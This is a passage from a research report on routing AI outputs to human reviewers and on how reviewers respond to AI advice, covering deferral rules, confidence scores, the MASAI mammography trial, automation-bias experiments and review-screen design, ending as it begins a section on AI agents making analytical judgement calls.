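Suppose 500 recordings are noisy and another 500 come from patients with pacemakers. The model labels 70% of the noisy recordings correctly, and the cardiologist labels 65% correctly. On the pacemaker recordings, the model is right 90% of the time and the cardiologist 99%. A confidence threshold would send her the noisy recordings, and the number labeled correctly would fall from 350 to 325. The deferral rule would send her the pacemaker recordings, and the number labeled correctly would rise from 450 to 495.

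If the reviewer checks a two-way label instead of replacing it, and her time is not counted, the rule reduces to the break-even formula, with her catch rate and false alarm rate measured for that kind of case. If those two rates are the same for every kind of case, a plain confidence threshold is the right rule.

To learn the rule, the clinic needs past cases that were not used to train the model. Each case needs a reference answer, the model's answer, the person's answer and whatever facts the software will have when it makes the choice. The person should have worked under the same conditions as in practice, including whether she could see the model's label. A rule that chooses among five cardiologists needs enough cases answered by each of them.

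The person's answers are the hardest to collect because, once the rule is running, she reads only the cases it selects for her. The clinic never finds out whether she would now do better on the others. Giving her a random sample of those cases solves this problem too. The clinic also needs new data when it changes the model or its staff.

### Sending part of a case

Some cases are too long for a person to check in full. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, studied which parts to send, using 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They divided peer review into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and whether the evidence supports the claims. A language model scored all ten, and a rule chose a few for human judgement. In its simplest form, the rule ranks aspect j by:

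**value of asking = βⱼ² × Var(Hⱼ⊥)**

Var(Hⱼ⊥) is the variation in human scores that remains after predicting them from the AI's scores, and βⱼ is how strongly that remainder affects the final rating. If the AI always scores clarity one point too high, a human score for clarity adds nothing, because subtracting one point corrects the error. If the AI gives nearly every paper the same score for evidence while human scores vary widely, a human score for evidence is worth collecting, as long as evidence matters to the final rating.

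Human judgements on three aspects, combined with the AI's scores, predicted a paper's average rating about as well as human judgements on all ten. With GPT-5-mini, the average error on a ten-point scale was 0.475 points with three aspects and 0.481 with all ten. Choosing the two aspects where the AI and the human would probably disagree most gave errors 0.08 to 0.14 points larger than the rule did.

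When choosing three aspects, the rule picked evidence, originality and significance for every paper, so a fixed checklist would have done equally well. Rules that adapted to each paper did no better.

A language model extracted the human judgements from published reviews, so no reviewer took part in the experiment. The ratings to be predicted came from the same reviews. When Tan and colleagues used one reviewer's judgements to predict the other reviewers' ratings, judgements on three aspects still gave 88.7% to 94.5% of the improvement gained from all ten. They make no claim about hours saved, because a reviewer has to read most of the paper whichever aspects she judges.

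The rule never selected ethics, which fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed. Under a statistical rule, asking about something that rarely varies has little value, even if the rare exceptions are serious. Tan and colleagues recommend that the organisation name such aspects in advance and always have a person judge them. They also recommend full human review of a random share of cases, because an AI model can repeat the same error in many cases. Clinics would need the same safeguards for rare but dangerous heart rhythms.

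### What a confidence score measures

A score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of correct answers, so that labels with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. If a clinic reviews the lowest-scoring tenth of labels, it needs only a score that ranks wrong labels below right ones. Reviewing every label that scores below 0.9 also requires calibration, because otherwise the clinic cannot know how many labels it will have to review or how likely the rest are to be wrong.

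Rules that send uncertain outputs to a reviewer can be unreliable, flagging very different shares of outputs under set-ups with similar accuracy. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the UK Prime Minister into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable set-ups that differed in their instructions, examples or output format. Accuracy against human coding was between 68.2% and 70.3%. UK government guidance describes sending uncertain outputs to trained reviewers, so she applied one such rule and flagged every output with a score below 0.99. The rule flagged 0.9% of outputs under one set-up and 41.0% under another.

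Her default set-up flagged 36.0% of outputs, and accuracy among the rest was 83.6%, compared with 69.6% overall. About two thirds of the errors were therefore in the flagged outputs. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, nearly every score was close to 1, and the rule flagged 0.9% of outputs, which contained less than 2% of the errors.

This does not show that reasoning makes a model overconfident, because the software read the score from a single position in the text, which may have come before the final answer. The score may therefore have had little to do with that answer. An organisation could easily make the same mistake and still be able to say that people review all uncertain outputs. Yorke did not observe any reviewers, so the study measures only which outputs would reach them, not how they would handle those outputs.

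Disagreement between set-ups could also be used to choose which outputs people review. The eight set-ups gave differing labels to 291 of the 1,199 questions that all of them answered. Sending only those to people would leave 908 questions with a unanimous label, but 191 of these labels (21%) differed from the human coding. Some of the human labels may be wrong, but eight versions of one model can easily share an error, and reviewers would not see the questions where all eight made the same one.

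### Confident errors in exam grading

Cvengros and Kortemeyer (2025), in *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence*, tested three ways to decide which grades a person should check. OpenAI's o4-mini graded 13,616 answers by 296 students at ETH Zurich, and the researchers compared its grades with those of teaching assistants. One method protects students from unfairly low grades by accepting the AI's grade only if the AI awards at least a set share of the points, and sending all other answers to a person.

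| AI grades accepted | Share of all answers | Accepted grades that are too low | Accepted grades that are too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 24% | 14% |
| Half credit or more | 47% | 11% | 25% |
| Full credit only | 27% | 0% | 20% |

The strictest version removes the low grades but leaves one accepted grade in five too high. Cvengros and Kortemeyer recommend accepting full-credit grades with confidence. That is reasonable if the aim is to avoid harming students, and the average excess was only 0.12 points. It is a weaker check on accuracy, because students seldom complain about points they did not earn, so these errors would probably go unnoticed.

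Another method predicts each score from estimates of the student's ability and the question's difficulty. It sends an answer to a person if the AI's grade differs from the prediction by more than half the available credit. The method accepted 85% of the grades. Total scores then matched the assistants' totals more closely, but the share of exact matches on single answers stayed at 64%.

The graph-drawing question shows why such a filter can fail. The AI's grade matched the assistants' on only 33% of these answers, yet the filter accepted 278 of the 296. If a model misgrades nearly everyone on a question, the question looks hard and the bad grades look normal. The simplest method avoids this by sending all drawings and graphs to people, because the AI is known to read them badly.

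The study is a limited test of deferral. Only one assistant graded each question, so some of the reference grades may be wrong, and nobody regraded the deferred answers with the AI's grade in front of them.

### The MASAI trial

The largest test of routing among this report's sources is a Swedish breast cancer screening trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial tested whether an AI model could select the mammograms that need only one reader.

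*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial in which software randomly assigned each woman to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the model Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the scores, and for scores of 8 to 10 they could also see marks on suspicious areas after first looking without them. A radiologist always made the final decision on whether to call a woman back for more tests.

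An early safety analysis covered about 80,000 women. The AI group needed 46,345 readings and the control group 83,231, a reduction of 44.3%. Cancers in the AI group were concentrated at the top of the scale:

| Risk score | Examinations | Radiologists per examination | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 |

Examinations with the top score made up 7% of the total and contained 85% of the cancers found. These figures may make the score look slightly more accurate than it is, because two people checked those examinations for cancer and only one person checked the others.

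A better test is to count interval cancers, which appear after a clear result and before the next screening round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the trial, which randomised 105,934 women and excluded 19 of them. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This rules out an increase of more than 20%, which was the trial's aim, but does not show a decrease.

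Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got a clear result. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the full trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, but that none of its analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

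MASAI is strong evidence that this combination of routing, scores and marks can cut the number of readings by almost half without missing more cancers. The trial cannot separate their effects, because no group had routing alone. The marks may explain more of the extra cancers found than the routing does. The trial also took place at a single centre with mostly experienced radiologists, and a person read every image. It therefore does not show that the clinic could leave 9,000 heart recordings unread.

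Confident misses also remain a problem in mammography. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the Transpara version used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening, the share stayed at about 45%, so more than half would have gone to a single reader with either version. Many of them were probably invisible at the time. Gommers (2026), in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, cites estimates that 17% to 58% of interval cancers are visible in hindsight on the earlier image.

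A score can also trigger extra human review. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's results. Examinations that the AI scored above a set threshold went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them. This can catch a cancer that both radiologists missed, but it doesn't reduce the number of readings.

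### How the queue changes the reviewer

Reviewers judge differently when they know that the cases have been sorted. Lång and colleagues designed the MASAI trial expecting that radiologists who knew the risk score would call back fewer healthy women from the low-risk group and miss fewer cancers in the high-risk group. The overall false-positive rate was 1.5% in both arms of the early analysis, so the scores did not appear to increase false positives, though the researchers warn that radiologists may come to rely on the scores too much over time.

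The same logic applies to the heart recordings, where the least confident tenth has about three correct labels for every wrong one, compared with 24 in a random batch. If all errors are equally serious, a cardiologist should overturn a label on much weaker evidence in the low-confidence queue than in a random batch. If the clinic mixes audit recordings into that queue without marking them, she may apply the same threshold to them, overturn too many labels and make the model look worse than it is. If she reads the audit recordings as a separate batch, she may miss the few errors they contain. Having her label them without seeing the model's label or score avoids much of this, because she then interprets each recording herself instead of deciding whether to overturn a label.

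Cases the model is uncertain about may also be hard for people. The worked example assumed that the cardiologists catch 70% of errors in all recordings. If that rate fell to 50% for the recordings with the lowest model confidence, they would catch 120 errors instead of 168. The clinic should therefore measure the catch rate separately in the queue and in the random sample. Cvengros and Kortemeyer point out one advantage of hard cases, which is that teaching assistants learn more from grading ambiguous answers than from grading routine ones.

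## Reviewing outputs that are right or wrong

Once a recording reaches the cardiologist, the value of the check depends on how she treats the model's label. Researchers study this by giving people AI advice on cases with a known answer, and they often make some of the advice wrong on purpose. They find both automation bias and its opposite, under-reliance, in which people give good advice too little weight. The same reviewer can show both, and a remedy for one can make the other worse.

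### A heart-sound model that gets worse

An experiment from November 2026 comes close to the clinic's situation. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI model. The paper describes them all as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors. The participants read that the model had reached 96% accuracy in testing, but the researchers had set its labels by hand. Of the first 10 labels, 9 were right, followed by 6 of the next 10, 5 of the third 10 and none of the last 10.

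Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. Nine of the first ten labels were correct, so participants could have scored 90% by accepting every label. Their 81% means they rejected between 10% and 21% of the correct labels, depending on how often they caught the wrong one. In the last block every label was wrong, so the 58% is the share of wrong labels they caught.

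Half of the participants classified each sound before they saw the label, and could then change their answer. Their first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the start, but their final answers got worse. They were therefore abandoning correct answers after seeing the label. From the second block on, people did worse with the model than without it.

In the last block, people who judged before seeing the label scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the label first. Schlicker and colleagues had expected an independent first answer to protect people from wrong labels. With 24 people in each group and widely scattered scores, the gap has a margin of error of about 14 points, so it is weak evidence that judging first does harm. It is better evidence that judging first brings no large benefit when a model performs this badly.

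Only 12.5% of participants mentioned the decline without a prompt, and only 37.5% reported it when the researchers asked about changes in the system. The early decline was hard to spot. A participant who is right on 75% of the sounds, and whose mistakes are independent of the model's, would disagree with it on about 3 of the first ten sounds, 4 or 5 of the second ten, 5 of the third and 7 or 8 of the last. A change from 3 to 5 could easily be chance, but the disagreements in the last ten should have stood out.

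Sánchez describes a similar failure in real use. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians, who dealt with the alerts one patient at a time, had not recognised how poorly it performed.

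The heart-sound experiment has two main confounds. The blocks always came in the same order, so fatigue or practice could have affected the results. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign of error. Both confounds are somewhat less worrying because people who judged first were just as tired and saw the same mismatched pictures, yet their unaided first answers were not significantly less accurate. The mismatch may still have made them doubt their own readings and defer to the model more easily. Also, few real models drop from 90% to 0% accuracy within forty cases, and a slower or patchier decline might be harder to notice.

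### The same wrong advice from a colleague

The heart-sound experiment cannot show whether people defer to AI in particular or to advice in general. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list showing which were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The suggestion was too harsh for teachers who saw four correct answers, where the fair mark was 8, and too lenient for those who saw one, where it was 2. The researchers randomly attributed the suggestion to a colleague or to an AI grader, and measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one.

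| Suggested mark | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Difference in averages | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.12 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Goulas and colleagues report that the gap for harsh marks was 22% larger with the AI label. They get this figure by dividing the adjusted difference of 0.30 by 1.38. The difference in plain averages is only 14%. The adjustment accounts for the teacher's subject, county, age, experience and other traits. It is a legitimate way to analyse a randomised experiment, but the size of the effect depends on it.

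The label made no detectable difference for lenient marks. But the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, so this result alone does not rule out an influence. In a combined analysis, however, the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks.

The label also mattered less than the suggestion itself. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark still gave marks 1.38 points from the fair one, even though they had the correct answers in front of them. The AI label widened that gap by 0.2 or 0.3 points. No group marked these exercises without a suggestion, so some of the gap may reflect the teachers' usual marking habits.

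Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to how able teachers thought the AI was. This explanation is doubtful, because teachers rated the AI less able than the colleague whether the mark was harsh or lenient, and they gave these ratings after choosing their own marks.

Physicians also lose accuracy when a language model gives them wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned 44 physicians to receive either sound advice on six written cases or advice with serious errors in three of them. The physicians could choose when to consult the advice. Those with sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases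 was about twice as large.

Zwaan and colleagues replied that wrong information from any source misleads physicians. The trial cannot test this because nobody in it received wrong advice from a person. Sánchez cites a 2021 experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. Together with the teachers' results, this suggests that Zwaan and colleagues are largely right. A clinic still has to protect its reviewers from wrong labels, but a second cardiologist may also be misled if she can see what the first one wrote.

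### Wrong marks and missing marks on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment that found much larger effects. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

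| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced group gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still got over half of the ratings wrong. The table compares wrong suggestions with right ones, not with unaided reading, so if right suggestions raised the scores, it overstates the harm done by wrong ones. Sánchez points out that the suggestions' 30% error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use. No patient's care depended on the ratings.

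An AI system can also mislead by failing to flag something. Sánchez reports a 2026 eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time when using AI. They had apparently assumed that unmarked areas were clear. The study was small and used an unusually large share of AI errors, but the clinic should expect a similar risk when its model labels a diseased heart "normal".

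### Why people give up a correct reading

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a figure or answer one has already seen. Goulas and colleagues observed it in the teachers, whose marks stayed too close to the suggested 5. Anchoring cannot easily explain why people in the heart-sound experiment abandoned answers they had already given, because their own answers should have anchored them.

Loss of confidence fits that result better. Participants' confidence in their first answers had fallen significantly by the third block, although those answers were no less accurate. Their trust in the model did not fall significantly until the fourth block. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led people to doubt themselves when they should have doubted the model.

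Giving way may even have been reasonable, given what they had read. Suppose a participant believes that the model is right 96% of the time and she is right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. When they disagree about a two-way label, exactly one of them is right, and the odds in favour of the model are:

**(0.96 × 0.20) / (0.04 × 0.80) = 6**

She should then accept the model's label, which has a six-in-seven chance of being right. But if the model's accuracy has dropped to 50%, the odds that its label is right are only 0.25, and she should keep her own answer, which is right four times out of five. Her reasoning is sound in both cases, but she will make the wrong choice if she relies on an outdated accuracy figure.

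People also miss things that rarely occur, even when they can look for as long as they like, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured it in a working hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of the images showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in one session, where half showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work and 12% in the session. Of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work, 7 were found by all six radiologists in the session.

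The settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer. In the session, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient's care was at stake. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, which would have made the measured effect smaller.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect mainly to a change in people's decision threshold (the criterion in signal detection theory) and much less to a loss of ability. When targets are rare, people want more evidence before they report one. One leading account adds a second threshold, for how long to search before giving up.

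An error by a good AI model is also a rare target. If the heart model is wrong 2% of the time, one in fifty of the labels the cardiologist reviews is wrong, and she will probably come to expect no errors. Evans and colleagues studied missed cancers rather than missed AI errors, so the size of the effect may differ. As the earlier calculations showed, a higher threshold suits rare errors only when missing one is not far more harmful than making a needless change.

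### When people reject good advice

A reviewer who distrusts the model can also make mistakes. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) studied 227 radiologists who estimated the probability of disease from chest X-rays, with and without an AI model's estimates. The model was more accurate than 78% of them. When radiologists could see the model's estimates, their own moved about 18% closer to the model's, but their accuracy did not improve on average. It did improve when they had access to the patient's clinical history, which the model did not have.

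To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines evidence correctly. Odds are useful here, because independent pieces of evidence multiply them. Let L be how many times likelier the model's output is if the disease is present than if it is absent. The researchers describe the radiologist's final estimate as:

**log(final odds) = log(her own odds) + b × log(L)**

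If b is 1, she gives the model full weight. Agarwal and colleagues found that b was below 1, so radiologists gave the model too little weight. The radiologists also treated the model's estimate as independent of their own, although both were based largely on the same X-ray.

Suppose the cardiologist thinks there is a 20% chance that a heart is diseased, or odds of 1 to 4, and the model's output has an L of 4. If the model's evidence is entirely new to her, the odds should rise to 1 to 1, or 50%. With b at one half, they rise only to 1 to 2, or 33%, so she gives the output too little weight. But if the model reacted to the same odd-looking beat that she had already considered, its output adds nothing and she should stay at 20%, so moving to 33% gives it too much weight. Unless she knows what the model reacted to, she cannot tell which mistake she is making.

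This helps to explain why AI estimates improved radiologists' accuracy when the model was confident that a disease was absent, but lowered it when the model was uncertain. It also helps to explain why the estimates improved accuracy for radiologists who were unsure but lowered it for those already confident that nothing was wrong. Giving the estimates too little weight could not alone have lowered accuracy, because a radiologist whose judgement moves in the right direction, but not far enough, still becomes more accurate.

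The reference answers came from the combined opinions of five chest specialists, so some may be wrong, though other ways of defining them gave similar results. The model dates from 2019, and people may treat a newer one differently.

Agarwal and colleagues found too little reliance on AI, whereas Dratsch and colleagues found too much. Dratsch and colleagues counted wrong suggestions separately, while Agarwal and colleagues averaged over right and wrong advice. A radiologist who gives a model too little weight on average can still follow it in many of the cases where it is wrong. The radiologists in the Dratsch study also saw a single suggested category, after ten correct suggestions in a row, while those in the Agarwal study saw probabilities, after studying fifty examples of the model's output.

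A trial in working clinics found no sign that physicians were copying AI advice. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers tested whether a classifier could tell which notes came from physicians who had the chatbot's help. The classifier did little better than chance, and diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly between physicians with and without that help. The physicians may have relied on their own judgement, or they may have made little use of the chatbot. The researchers did not plant errors, so the trial cannot show how these physicians would have responded to wrong advice.

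### Judging before seeing the answer

The most obvious defence against anchoring is for reviewers to form their own judgement before seeing the AI's, but experiments have produced mixed results on whether this works. The benefit might be largest when people and AI both reason at length. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested such a setting in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), asking 70 US physicians to diagnose written cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Some physicians saw the AI's analysis first, and others answered first and then revised their answer. The AI also compared its analysis with the physician's and pointed out disagreements.

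Physicians scored 85% when the AI answered first and 82% when they answered first, compared with 75% using ordinary references such as medical databases. The 3-point difference could be chance, since the trial was too small to detect a difference of less than about 10 points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first. The AI alone scored about as well as either group, at 87% to 90% depending on which of the paper's figures one uses.

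Everett and colleagues also found anchoring in the AI. They checked 58 cases to see whether all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list. This happened in 48% of cases when the AI had received the physician's answer, but in only 3% when it had not. Telling the AI to ignore the physician's answer did not prevent this. A reviewer who wants an independent second opinion from a language model should therefore get its answer before sharing their own.

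Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found a clearer benefit from judging first. Participants searched mammograms for rare cancers, with software marking suspicious areas. Those who saw the marks only after searching missed fewer cancers than those who saw them from the start, and raised no more false alarms.

| Study | Task | Advice | Result of judging first |
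|---|---|---|---|
| Schlicker and colleagues | Label heart sounds | One label, increasingly wrong | No benefit |
| Everett and colleagues | Diagnose written cases | Several diagnoses with reasons, mostly good | Similar overall, worse on final decisions |
| Kunar | Find rare cancers on images | Marks on suspicious areas | Fewer misses |

The difference may be due to the tasks. When people search before seeing the AI's marks, the marks can't narrow that first search, and people can then go back and check each marked place. A bare label on a heart sound gives them nothing to check, so they can only choose between their own judgement and the AI's. Where the AI is usually better than the person, as in the written cases, committing to an answer first may also make good advice harder to accept. No experiment has compared these explanations directly.

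Judging first is useful even where it does not improve the final answer, because it leaves a record of what the reviewer thought without the AI. Schlicker and colleagues could tell that people were abandoning correct readings only because they had such a record.

Judging a case before seeing the AI's output may also preserve reviewers' skill. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland whose centres introduced AI. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of cases before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without a control group, so a change in patients could also explain the drop. Nobody has yet shown that judging first would prevent a loss of skill.

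### Explanations and displays of uncertainty

An explanation should help a reviewer most when it is quicker to check than the case itself. A cardiologist can look at three beats that the heart model points to, but if the model writes a fluent paragraph on why the heart is probably healthy, she may have to interpret the whole trace to test the argument. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to advice that is harder to verify, and that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

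The form of the explanation matters too. In a 2026 study by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, radiologists did best when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Step-by-step text may have helped because it gives a reader more places to notice a mistake.

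But an explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. Sánchez warns that many methods only approximate the model's process after it has answered, that a small change in the input can alter the explanation, and that two methods can contradict each other about the same output. A highlighted beat is therefore worth looking at, but the highlighting does not prove that the model relied on that beat.

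In RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, Dratsch suggests showing the probability of each output, and Schlicker and colleagues also recommend uncertainty indicators. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues saw probabilities, but probabilities in the middle of the range still made their decisions worse. The experiment had no group that saw only labels, so probabilities may still be better than labels alone. However, it shows that people can see that a model is unsure and still combine its estimate badly with their own.

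Agarwal and colleagues propose withholding the AI's estimate in some cases. In their calculations, the best policy left most decisions to either the radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance. For the heart model, this would mean hiding the labels it gives with middling confidence and letting the cardiologist read those traces unaided. The clinic would have to test this policy on its own recordings.

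### Nudges

A nudge changes how a choice appears without removing any option. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 72 physicians trained in AI. They all worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the cases contained serious planted errors. Half also saw the model's benchmark accuracy, along with a score and a traffic light for each piece of advice. The light was based on ratings from three language models from different families.

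Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the same team's earlier trial, flawed advice had lowered physicians' scores by about 14 points, so the nudge may recover about half of the loss, although the participants and set-up were not identical.

This is the most encouraging result for any remedy here, but the traffic light does more than remind people to be careful. It also adds assessments from three other models, which may account for most of the benefit. The trial cannot separate the light's effect from that of the benchmark figure, since physicians saw either both or neither. In the heart-sound experiment, a high accuracy figure may have made people too ready to defer. A warning about the particular case would at least help the reviewer see when to distrust the general figure. But if the three models share an error, the light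 will wrongly show green.

### Training, feedback and workload

General training in AI offers limited protection. The 44 physicians in the earlier trial by Qazi and colleagues had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, but flawed advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. Among the Greek teachers, the AI label clearly affected those who felt confident with technology and had no detectable effect on the rest, though the difference between the two groups is uncertain.

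Skill at the task seems to help more. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners did. In the word-puzzle study by Benk and Miller, however, knowledge did not change people's threshold for accepting an AI recommendation. The results are compatible if experts are as willing as beginners to accept advice but better at recognising when it is wrong.

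Feedback can help reviewers learn when to trust the model, but it can also lead them to stop looking for errors. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets only when they were told after each case whether they had been right. Apparently, after many "nothing here" answers in a row were confirmed, they came to expect nothing. In one mammography task, feedback that emphasised missed cancers made people report cancer too often. A clinic that gives feedback should therefore include a good number of missed errors, without making them seem more common than they are.

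Another option is to give reviewers short practice sessions with frequent targets and feedback. Caruso and colleagues cite work in which such a session lowered people's threshold in the ordinary work that followed. The benefit may be hard to reproduce. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the effect particularly stubborn, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test images with known targets did not improve detection beyond what a second reader achieved.

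Money alone may not make people more careful. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a $120 bonus that depended on accuracy, and it made no significant difference. Dratsch suggests making people feel accountable for their decisions, a different incentive that still needs to be tested.

Limits on workload make sense, but the evidence for them is indirect, because none of the main experiments here varied how much people had to review. Caruso and colleagues cite work in which a forced delay before answering reduced the low-prevalence effect, which suggests that rushing contributes to it. AI advice also doesn't necessarily save time. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists spent an average of 2.8 minutes on each patient, and AI estimates slowed them by about 4%. At that pace, 1,000 readings take about 47 hours. A manager who allows only 20 hours because "the AI has already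 done the work" leaves little more than a minute for each. The clinic should time its cardiologists on unaided readings and allow at least as long for the review.

### Laying out the review screen

The evidence does not support a single best screen, but the clinic could start with this sequence and test it:

1. Show the trace and the patient's details without the model's label. The cardiologist enters a provisional answer, which the software saves. If this takes too long for every recording, the clinic can require it for a random share and for patients at high risk.
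2. Show the model's label beside her answer, with its error rate in recent audits of similar recordings. The supplier's old test result should not appear there, because it may no longer be true.
3. If the answers differ, highlight the part of the trace that seems to have influenced the model and let her measure it. She then keeps or changes her answer and records the reason in a few words. "The model is usually right" is a reason to investigate the disagreement further.
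4. If the answers agree on "normal", remind her that the model can miss disease. The exact wording needs a trial of its own, since *The message matters* found that changes to a computer's recommendation affect how well people detect rare cancers.
5. Where the model's confidence is middling, leave the label out until she has given her final answer. The software can then reveal it for comparison, and a colleague can settle any disagreement.

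Accepting a label should take about as much effort as changing it. If accepting takes one click but changing means filling in a form with six fields, a tired cardiologist has a reason to accept the label even when it is wrong.

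## Reviewing judgement calls and work beyond the reviewer's expertise

A heart label is right or wrong, and a cardiologist can check it by reading the trace herself. Much of the work that people now give AI agents involves judgement calls instead. Suppose the clinic has offered same-day appointments for a year, and its manager asks an agent to work out from the records whether they have reduced hospital admissions. The agent has to decide whether to count every patient or only those who used the service, and a competent analyst could defend either choice. There is no reference answer for this decision, so nobody can calculate a catch rate.

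The agent also has to write a statistical program. The program can be plainly wrong, but the manager who signs the report cannot read code. She will catch almost none of its errors unless she finds a way to check work she cannot do herself.

### A trial with fifty analysts

The best evidence on judgement calls comes from a randomised trial that the AI company Anthropic published in October 2026 in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin). Fifty practitioners of causal inference (the statistics of cause and effect) analysed data with the AI coding agent Claude Code, running the model Claude Opus 4.8, and then recommended a policy.

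The task concerned a fictional farming cooperative with a paid advisory service, which about 40% of its members had joined. The board wanted to expand the service if it raised productivity by roughly 3% to 4%, but had not defined productivity. The analysts had to make four choices before they could give an estimate, and then a recommendation:

| Decision | One defensible option | The other |
|---|---|---|
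| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method | Compare how enrolled and other farms changed over time | Compare the farms directly, adjusting for known differences |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | The full membership |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Bigger producers count for more |
| Recommendation | Expand the service | Discontinue it |

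*现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that each analytical choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold.

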